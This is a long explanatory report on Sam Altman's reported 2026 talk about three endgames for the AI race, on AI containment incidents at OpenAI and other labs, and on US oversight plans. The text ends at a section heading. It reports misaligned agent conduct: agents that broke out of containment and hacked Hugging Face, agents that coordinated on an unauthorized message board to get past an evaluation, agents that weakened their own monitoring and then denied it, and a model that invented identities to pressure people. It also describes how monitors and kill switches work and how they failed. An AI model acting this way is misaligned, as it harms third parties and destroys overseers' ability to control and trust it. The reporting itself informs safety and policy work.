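# Sam Altman's October 2026 talk to OpenAI staff on three endgames for the AI race

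## What Altman told OpenAI staff and how it became known

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In the week before October 19, 2026, he talked to OpenAI's staff about the race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. He described three ways the race might end. An international agency could enforce safety rules on AI developers, the leading developers could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it cut all the others off from the chips they need. Altman reportedly leaned toward the agency, called victory for a single company terrible, and said OpenAI had to decide within a year which path to push for.

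Altman gave the talk at an internal meeting. It became public on October 19, when The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, published *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* by Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati. The reporters relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting. Most details have reached the wider public through other outlets' summaries of the article, several of them in Chinese. These outlets mix Altman's words with the reporters' paraphrase, and sometimes with their own explanations.

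### The companies and the terms

OpenAI's main rivals are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They belong to a small group of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a vice president of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with a group of colleagues. He founded Anthropic the next year. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), traces the split to a disagreement over how to build and govern AI safely. Relations between the two chief executives are still cool. At a summit in India in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi got the business leaders on stage to raise their hands together. Most of them joined hands, but Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, each held up a fist.

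All the frontier labs depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). A lab without enough GPUs cannot train a competitive model, however good its researchers are, so a company that controlled the GPU supply would also control who could stay in the race.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. Ordinarily, a company that trails by a few months can hope to catch up by hiring people and copying methods. But the gains from RSI could compound. If it worked well enough, the leader's AI would improve faster than the follower's at every step, and a lead of a few months could become permanent. OpenAI and its rivals are all working toward RSI, as Xinzhiyuan points out, so the worst outcome Altman described to his staff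 starts from something his own company is trying to build.

### The three paths

The fullest summary, Long Yue's (龙玥) *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists the paths in order. Altman started with an international organization that would enforce AI safety standards, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He has publicly argued for something similar since 2023.

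The talk is less clear about how much power he wants such an agency to have. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), says that developers could continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety constraints once a model's abilities passed a certain threshold. The Pakistani newspaper The News International, in *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), lists strict safety protocols, audits before release and independent verification across all the frontier labs. These details may be the outlets' own interpretations. Huxiu notes that Altman's remarks did not make clear whether the agency could delay a release, enter a laboratory or get access to an unreleased model, and those powers would largely determine whether the agency could restrain anyone.

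Altman called the merger the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. About ten years ago Hassabis suggested an AI institution like CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries founded in 1954. In Altman's version, the main AI companies would either in effect become one entity or stay separate and channel their work through a shared one. The entity would supply new models to the countries that cooperate. The summaries differ slightly on whether the companies would pool their research or only the results. Nobody has reported that Google or Anthropic agreed to any of this, and Hassabis's own recent proposals stop far short of a merger.

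Altman called the remaining path the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who has warned for years that advanced AI threatens human survival. Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* with Nate Soares, and Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) marked its first anniversary in September 2026 under the same title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the plan, one developer reaches RSI before anyone else, grows enormously rich from it and uses the money to deprive every other developer of compute, or, in the phrase that made the headlines, to "melt everyone else's GPUs". The reported weapon is economic power, so "melt" presumably means buying up chips or blocking their supply. According to The Information's sources, the name also came across inside OpenAI as a dig at Anthropic.

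Altman rejected this path as soon as he had described it. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, explaining that he had included it for completeness. According to the summaries, he objected that it would let a single company control advanced AI. He told staff that he wants humans to stay in control of the technology and does not want power in the industry to become too concentrated.

Altman also said that the other two endgames, an agency and a merger, would be hard to reach because each would require large-scale coordination among companies or governments. In the meantime, he said, OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

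### Altman's words and other people's

Very little of what Altman said is available in his original English. The table sorts the main remarks by the form in which they reached the public.

| Remark | Form | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| "Obviously I think that one's terrible" | Direct quotation | In English in The News International; in Chinese translation in Long and Xinzhiyuan |
| "melt everyone else's GPUs" | Direct quotation | In the headline of The Information, as "melts"; in The News International; in translation in the Chinese accounts |
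| "Demis plan" and "Eliezer plan" | Names that the outlets attribute to Altman | All four summaries |
| He leans toward an international agency | Paraphrase | All four summaries |
| OpenAI must decide within a year which path to push for | Paraphrase | Long and Huxiu |
| Humans should keep control, and power should not concentrate | Paraphrase | Long and Huxiu |
| There are too few workable "speed limits" for AI | Paraphrase around a quoted term | Huxiu and Xinzhiyuan |
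| OpenAI cannot afford to lose ground | Paraphrase in English; partly in quotation marks in Chinese | The News International, Long and Huxiu |

The quotation about the third path is the best-supported part of the account. Two Chinese writers translated it independently of the English text in The News International, and their versions match it closely, which suggests that all three took it from the original article. Palazzolo and Efrati in turn got it from people who knew what happened at the meeting. It is not publicly known whether those people attended, took notes or quoted from memory.

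The evidence that Altman prefers an international agency is weaker than many headlines imply. In Xinzhiyuan's account, the two sources, who either heard him or spoke to people who had, said only that he *seemed* to favor it. The claim grew stronger as it was repeated, and the introduction to Long's article describes him as clearly supporting the agency. The impression is probably right, since he has long argued for such a body, but no known quote from this meeting shows him endorsing it.

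Reports also differ on what Altman said about competitors. The News International reports him telling staff that OpenAI cannot afford to lose ground. Long quotes him in Chinese as saying, roughly, that it "cannot give way in the competition", while Huxiu writes that OpenAI cannot bear the cost of falling behind. Long's version rules out slowing down, but under Huxiu's, OpenAI might still slow down if its rivals did the same. Without the original English it is impossible to tell which Altman meant, and the difference matters a good deal for how seriously to take his interest in an international agency.

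The accounts disagree about when Altman complained of a shortage of speed limits, meaning rules or agreements that would hold AI development to a safe pace. Xinzhiyuan reports that he said it at this meeting, which it calls an all-hands, while Huxiu reports that he had said it inside the company earlier. The complaint is evidence of what Altman thought in the fall of 2026, but he may not have made it in this talk.

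It is uncertain whether Altman even used the word "endgames", which appears in The Information's headline but outside the quotation marks. In the summary under that headline, the reporters describe the paths more modestly, as "three proposals the industry has discussed for how to safely develop AI". By their account, Altman was going through ideas that other people had already put forward, one of which he disliked. But "endgame" sounds like a forecast, and the "Eliezer plan" in particular has circulated as if he had predicted or even threatened it.

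Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI still has to choose a path, and Huxiu notes that the talk is not an official statement of the company's strategy. He had dismissed the path that ends with one company in charge, so in practice this left an agency, a merger, or some arrangement he did not mention.

Recent events help explain why Altman raised the subject in October. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents had got loose inside OpenAI over the summer, reached the internet and hacked other companies. The Trump administration was also setting up its first system for policing the developers of superintelligence. Staff who had spent weeks on emergency safety work had good reason to ask where the AI race was supposed to lead.

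### What has come out since

Nobody has published a transcript or recording, and only the week of the meeting is public. The summaries omit any qualifications Altman made to these remarks and any answers he gave to questions from staff. Neither Long nor The News International reports a response from OpenAI, Anthropic or Hassabis. Yudkowsky appears not to have replied publicly to the use of his name.

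On October 29, ten days after the report, the podcast *Cheeky Pint* released a conversation between Altman and its host, John Collison, titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. The title fits his reported distaste for a future in which one company controls advanced AI, though one company could run many systems and a merged institution could run just one. In the conversation, Altman criticized his own field for explaining badly why the technology's possible benefits justify its dangers. As he described it, an ordinary person listening to the industry's promises hears that he will have no job and no control over his own future.

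A month later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on November 30. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman had reportedly told staff that speed limits of this kind were scarce. Like the agency and the merger, the proposal depends on rival companies reaching an agreement.

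## AI incidents and pauses at OpenAI before the talk

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models about two weeks before Altman spoke to his staff in mid-October 2026. The company had interrupted training twice since July, both times after AI agents got onto the internet from environments that should have kept them offline. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as the ability to run code, to carry out a task of many steps by itself.

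### The intrusion into Hugging Face

From July 9 to 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Most of the activity came from a research model that was about the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

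At a security conference in Las Vegas in August, OpenAI employees Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton traced the trouble to May 7, when the company was testing an unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported from the session that the agents had worked together for months before the attack on Hugging Face. On July 4, an internal service the agents were using became unstable and went down, and the next day OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident. The attack began four days later. OpenAI therefore knew that something was wrong before its agents reached another company's servers, but it apparently did not know how far the problem went.

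Hugging Face found the intrusion when a language model sorting its security alerts picked out signs of a break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of over 17,000 events. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. Most of the attacking agents' actions failed, according to a timeline that Fortune (2026) published on July 29, but an AI attacker can try many routes and quickly replace those that fail, and enough of them worked.

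The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of Hugging Face's code repositories. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in any software it shipped, though this does not prove that the agents could not have made one. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The five datasets appeared to contain material related to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, which suggests the agents were looking for help with the test they were taking rather than trying to harm Hugging Face.

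After the incident, OpenAI let in three investigators for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, when people had assumed that only one or two were responsible, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

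Six days on site is a short time for an incident of this size, and OpenAI could redact the report. However, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cases METR marked. OpenAI published its own account the same day, after an inquiry with advice from the security firm CrowdStrike. In it, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

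### The August pause

OpenAI first responded in July by stopping its frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly soon, then went through the remaining work job by job.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scores well. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Other training continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both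 slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

The Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason. On August 7 OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach "Critical", the highest rating for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It confirmed the rating on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received the rating. The agents that broke out in July ran on a weaker model, so OpenAI had little reason to trust the same containment to hold Astra.

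According to the August post, OpenAI had also left some uses of tools unmonitored. It had concentrated its monitoring on models that its staff were using and on reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. If an alert points to a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

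OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. That is a considerable amount when GPUs are scarce, and a lab that skipped the monitoring could use the compute for its models instead. A careful lab therefore has some reason to want its rivals under the same rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

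### The September escape and the second pause

The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On September 20, an agent was working on a training task that involved searching the web. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

Asking a chatbot questions is much less serious than breaking into a company, and the escape was serious mainly because OpenAI had relied on it being impossible. The company had written a safety case for the training, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

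The second assumption held. The monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If the alert fell under the August rule, staff should have paused the work within half an hour unless they could show it was a false alarm.

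OpenAI stopped the affected run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all tool use by them. This halt was much broader than the one in August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, attributed the broader halt to the failure of the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face incident. During the halt, which lasted until October 1, the company looked for the cause and added two more layers of blocking, designed to work independently of each other.

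### Incidents at other labs

OpenAI's competitors had similar problems, though none of their disclosed incidents approached the scale of what happened at OpenAI in July. Some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests for which the company had deliberately turned off their normal safeguards against hacking. In one case, a contractor had set up the test environment incorrectly and left it connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that Anthropic had paused some of its work and had since resumed most of it under new safeguards. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, starting in April, and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

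In a more troubling case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. According to a news story reposted by the office of US Representative Lieu, the model invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. A more secure sandbox would not have prevented this, because the model already had permission to be online.

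Fortune reported that Anthropic has also built a system that scans a model's actions during a task. If an action looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, the system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person.

Meta disclosed during the summer that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system, after an independent testing company's faulty setup gave the model access to the internet. Axios wrote in August of recent cyber incidents "reported by every major AI lab", which would include Google, but a specific incident at Google is hard to confirm.

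Several of these failures began with a mistake by a person or a contractor, and Anthropic's models got online without having to break out of anything. But OpenAI's agents twice got past controls meant to contain them. An agreement among the labs would have to cover both kinds of failure. An inspector who checked only how well a lab had isolated its training environment would miss much of what went wrong in 2026.

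### The monitoring failures of October 3 and 6

In two more incidents, on October 3 and October 6, days after training resumed, agents doing internal coding work at OpenAI weakened the systems that the company uses to monitor its models. One of the agents later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The article's summary uses the milder word "weakened" instead of "disabled." Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not rate the failures among its most severe.

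The rating is easier to accept given the damage done than given what the failures imply. In September, the network restrictions failed, and monitoring was the safeguard that worked. Two weeks later, agents had interfered with the monitoring itself during ordinary work.

OpenAI published its report on October 20, the day after The Information's article about the talk. Both failures happened before the talk, but the public did not know about them when the article came out. Altman does not mention them in any published summary of the talk, and it is unclear how many people in the audience knew about them.

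### Dismissals and a resignation

The incidents also raised the question of who may talk about them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had shared information outside the company. A lab that trains models capable of hacking has secrets worth protecting, and most employers would act against a leak. But outsiders depend heavily on OpenAI's own reports to learn what its models have done. An employee who thinks a report is late or incomplete has few ways to correct it, and dismissals make those ways riskier, whatever the merits of each case.

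David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and argued that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants. A nuclear plant's operator generally has to satisfy a regulator that a reactor is safe before switching it on, and inspectors keep returning afterward. No AI lab worked under rules like that in October 2026.

OpenAI had been moving toward part of the same idea. On September 28, during the second pause, it published a paper on safety documents for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in other dangerous industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complications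 that nobody has seen before. Engineers assessing a reactor can usually draw on decades of experience with similar ones, whereas the safety case that failed on September 20 relied on an assumption about what a new model could not do.

### OpenAI's procedures since November

On November 18, a month after the talk, OpenAI set out its revised procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the release. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that recognize and block dangerous requests or actions.

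| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by OpenAI staff, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Release to individuals and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

Isolation matters most in the research stage because, in OpenAI's judgment, nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Models at this stage have not finished their safety training, and researchers may run them on a far larger scale than any customer does. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, for example. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

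If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system calls in security staff and stops the job automatically. Staff can also halt research jobs from a central system called the Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. The cutoff happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, but a faster switch helps only if the automatic stop works or staff decide quickly to use it. In September, most of the lost time came between the detection of the escape and the end of the run.

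The second stage looks more exposed, because once OpenAI's own staff start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. For example, a model that writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that does not. OpenAI also expects employees who use its coding agent to run a tool that sends risky actions back to them for a decision. The October failures happened during this kind of internal coding work, and the agents had weakened the sort of monitoring that OpenAI depends on there.

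Under the procedures, any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions at each stage. This might have given a worried researcher an alternative to taking concerns outside the company, but the final decision stays within OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards on site. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. It gives outsiders much more access than METR had during its six days in August, but OpenAI invited the assessors, and the arrangement does not oblige any other lab to let them in.

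## US oversight plans and the industry standards body in autumn 2026

When Altman spoke to his staff in October 2026, no federal law required American AI labs to let outside assessors in. The Trump administration was trying to oversee the labs mainly through voluntary agreements, sometimes backed by threats, and the labs were planning their own standards body. The Information connected the talk with the administration's effort, which was moving quickly. The White House's new AI task force held its first official meeting that same week.

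### Review of models before release

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their models before public release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump signed a broader executive order on June 2, after postponing an earlier version. The period for reviewing a model shrank from 90 days to 30 during the delay, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

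The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The partners can then use the model to find and fix security flaws at, for example, hospitals, banks and utilities before attackers have anything similar.

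All of this is voluntary, and the order does not authorize a mandatory license or permit. The review would also have missed much of what went wrong at OpenAI, because it covers hacking ability shortly before release, and most of the July attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The order separately directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

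Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much harder line. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The label seems fair, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

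*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026), published four days before the action against Anthropic, criticized the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Ordinary rulemaking is slow because an agency has to publish a proposal, collect comments, and often defend the final rule in court. The best argument for leaving the decision to officials is that new models arrive faster than this process can finish. But officials with so much discretion could also punish a company they dislike or go easy on one they favor, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

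The administration has not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to enforce a request for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November. Conner's unanswered questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, but that reason does not justify withholding who has to submit to a review.

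### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where six developers signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests he does not expect a court to enforce it.

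Five days later Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. It has that name because he has tried to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The chair is Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Some outlets call the group the Super Intelligence Task Force, but that is also the name of a separate unit that the Justice Department launched in November, according to Bonk's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

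The SIF took its first action before it had a charter. A model that Anthropic was testing had used the State Department's public website to submit 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September and told the department on October 8. The next day the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat. Its leaders said this process was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

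If the rule had existed earlier, the government might have heard from Anthropic a week or two sooner. It would still have waited months for Anthropic to notice what its model had done, because a company can report only what its monitoring detects.

The rule's binding force is also doubtful. Curi and colleagues called it a mandate but noted that the statement left the penalties and means of enforcement unclear. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. The SIF's leaders cited a memorandum of understanding with the frontier labs, presumably the September accord, as grounds for the rule, but their demand covers every AI company, including those that never signed.

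Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. The adoption began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends around February 12, 2027. The members also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. Its three parts will cover hacking and the protection of essential services; biological threats and technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability", which is the most relevant to the trouble at OpenAI.

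Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build the system through which labs warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. None of the reported tasks includes entering a laboratory or stopping a training run, so the SIF still falls far short of the inspectorate David Robinson had in mind when he compared AI labs to nuclear plants.

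Other parts of the government have looked more closely at training. On October 19, the day The Information's article appeared, federal standards and cybersecurity agencies released ten practices for handling incidents that occur while a company trains and evaluates agents. They worked with the NSA on the document, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026). The practices, which are also voluntary, cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped, a stage the June framework largely leaves out.

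Michael has threatened to use export controls against labs that refuse to cooperate, and after what happened to Anthropic in June, no lab can dismiss the threat. But export controls are poorly suited to safety. They can keep a finished model from its customers and cost the developer a great deal of money, but they don't help officials see what is happening inside a training cluster. The threat could also make labs less candid, since a lab that promptly discloses an incident gives the government evidence against itself. US aviation regulators address this problem by sparing pilots some penalties if they report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The SIF offered AI companies no such leniency in its October statement.

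### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines their firms, and can fine or expel them. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA, and the industry pays for much of its own policing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

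Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly urged AI companies on September 12 to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Amodei wanted developers to meet stricter safety requirements as their models became more capable, including evaluations, audits and interpretability testing, which examines a model's internal workings, International Business Times reported in *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that work on the body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

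At first the labs wanted the body to have federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and considered several well-known people to run it.

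The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. A common reporting standard would settle some questions that each lab now decides for itself, such as how to rate the severity of an incident like OpenAI's October monitoring failures. Under the plans, evaluators would also work inside the labs. OpenAI has since invited four organizations to do something similar.

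Accounts of the plan conflict on whether the authority would test models itself. If it only certified auditors, each lab would presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as public companies do with their accountants, and the auditor would have a reason to please the lab. Testers on the authority's staff would not depend on a single lab for their income. But they would need a lot of compute and access to the labs' most valuable secrets, and a lab might hesitate to open its models to a body its competitors help run.

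Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Nobody has said what the Standards Authority could do to a lab that broke its standards. FINRA can end a broker's career because people it bars cannot legally work for its member firms. A lab that left the authority could keep training models and lose little more than a certificate. That might change if insurers or large customers began to require the certificate, but it would take time.

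A common standard could spread the burden of monitoring across the three labs, but the benefit shrinks if a company outside the group skips the monitoring and catches up. Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticized letting the labs police themselves.

The government may still return to the plan. Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows that model as a supervisor. Permission alone would give the standards body official standing but would not make anyone responsible for checking its work. The body appears not to have opened as of early December 2026, though the companies'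 target date has not yet passed.

### Proposals for a federal law

Congress could create the powers that the SIF and the Standards Authority lack. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could halt the training or use of a model above a threshold of about $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers would also need two independent assessments a year.

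The power to halt training goes well beyond the June framework. Its value would depend on whether officials could act on expected harm or only after harm had occurred. No known incident in 2026 came close to the threshold, and if officials had to wait for one that met it, they could not prevent the first catastrophe. To act earlier, they would have to rely on forecasts of what a model might do, and the forecast in OpenAI's safety case failed in September. Assessments twice a year would also leave gaps. OpenAI had two escapes and two monitoring failures in the three months from July 9 to October 6.

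Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, object that rules of this kind entrench incumbents. Developers must pay for an assessment even if they have no customers, so the expense is harder for a newcomer to bear than for Anthropic or Google. A company that writes the first draft of a law may also be tempted to require what it already does. Both men have an interest in the outcome, because Meta competes with the labs behind the Standards Authority and Nvidia benefits when many companies bid for its chips, but this doesn't invalidate their argument about costs.

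One reply is that a high threshold would leave most companies alone. A rule about billion-dollar disasters would not affect a startup building an ordinary product, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford two assessments a year. The reply is weaker for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Those developers might have to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, because the Commerce Department could not halt the use of copies already on thousands of computers. The complaint about incumbents is stronger against the Standards Authority itself, where three leading companies would write standards for their own industry, within the limits of antitrust law.

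The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the strictest option before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reported that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the title indicates, the magazine thinks the definitions would cover existing systems.

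In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the first step of the "Eliezer plan", in which one developer reaches RSI before everyone else. But inspectors would have to distinguish AI that does the research from AI that only helps with it, and agents already do internal coding work at OpenAI.

### From national rules to an international agency

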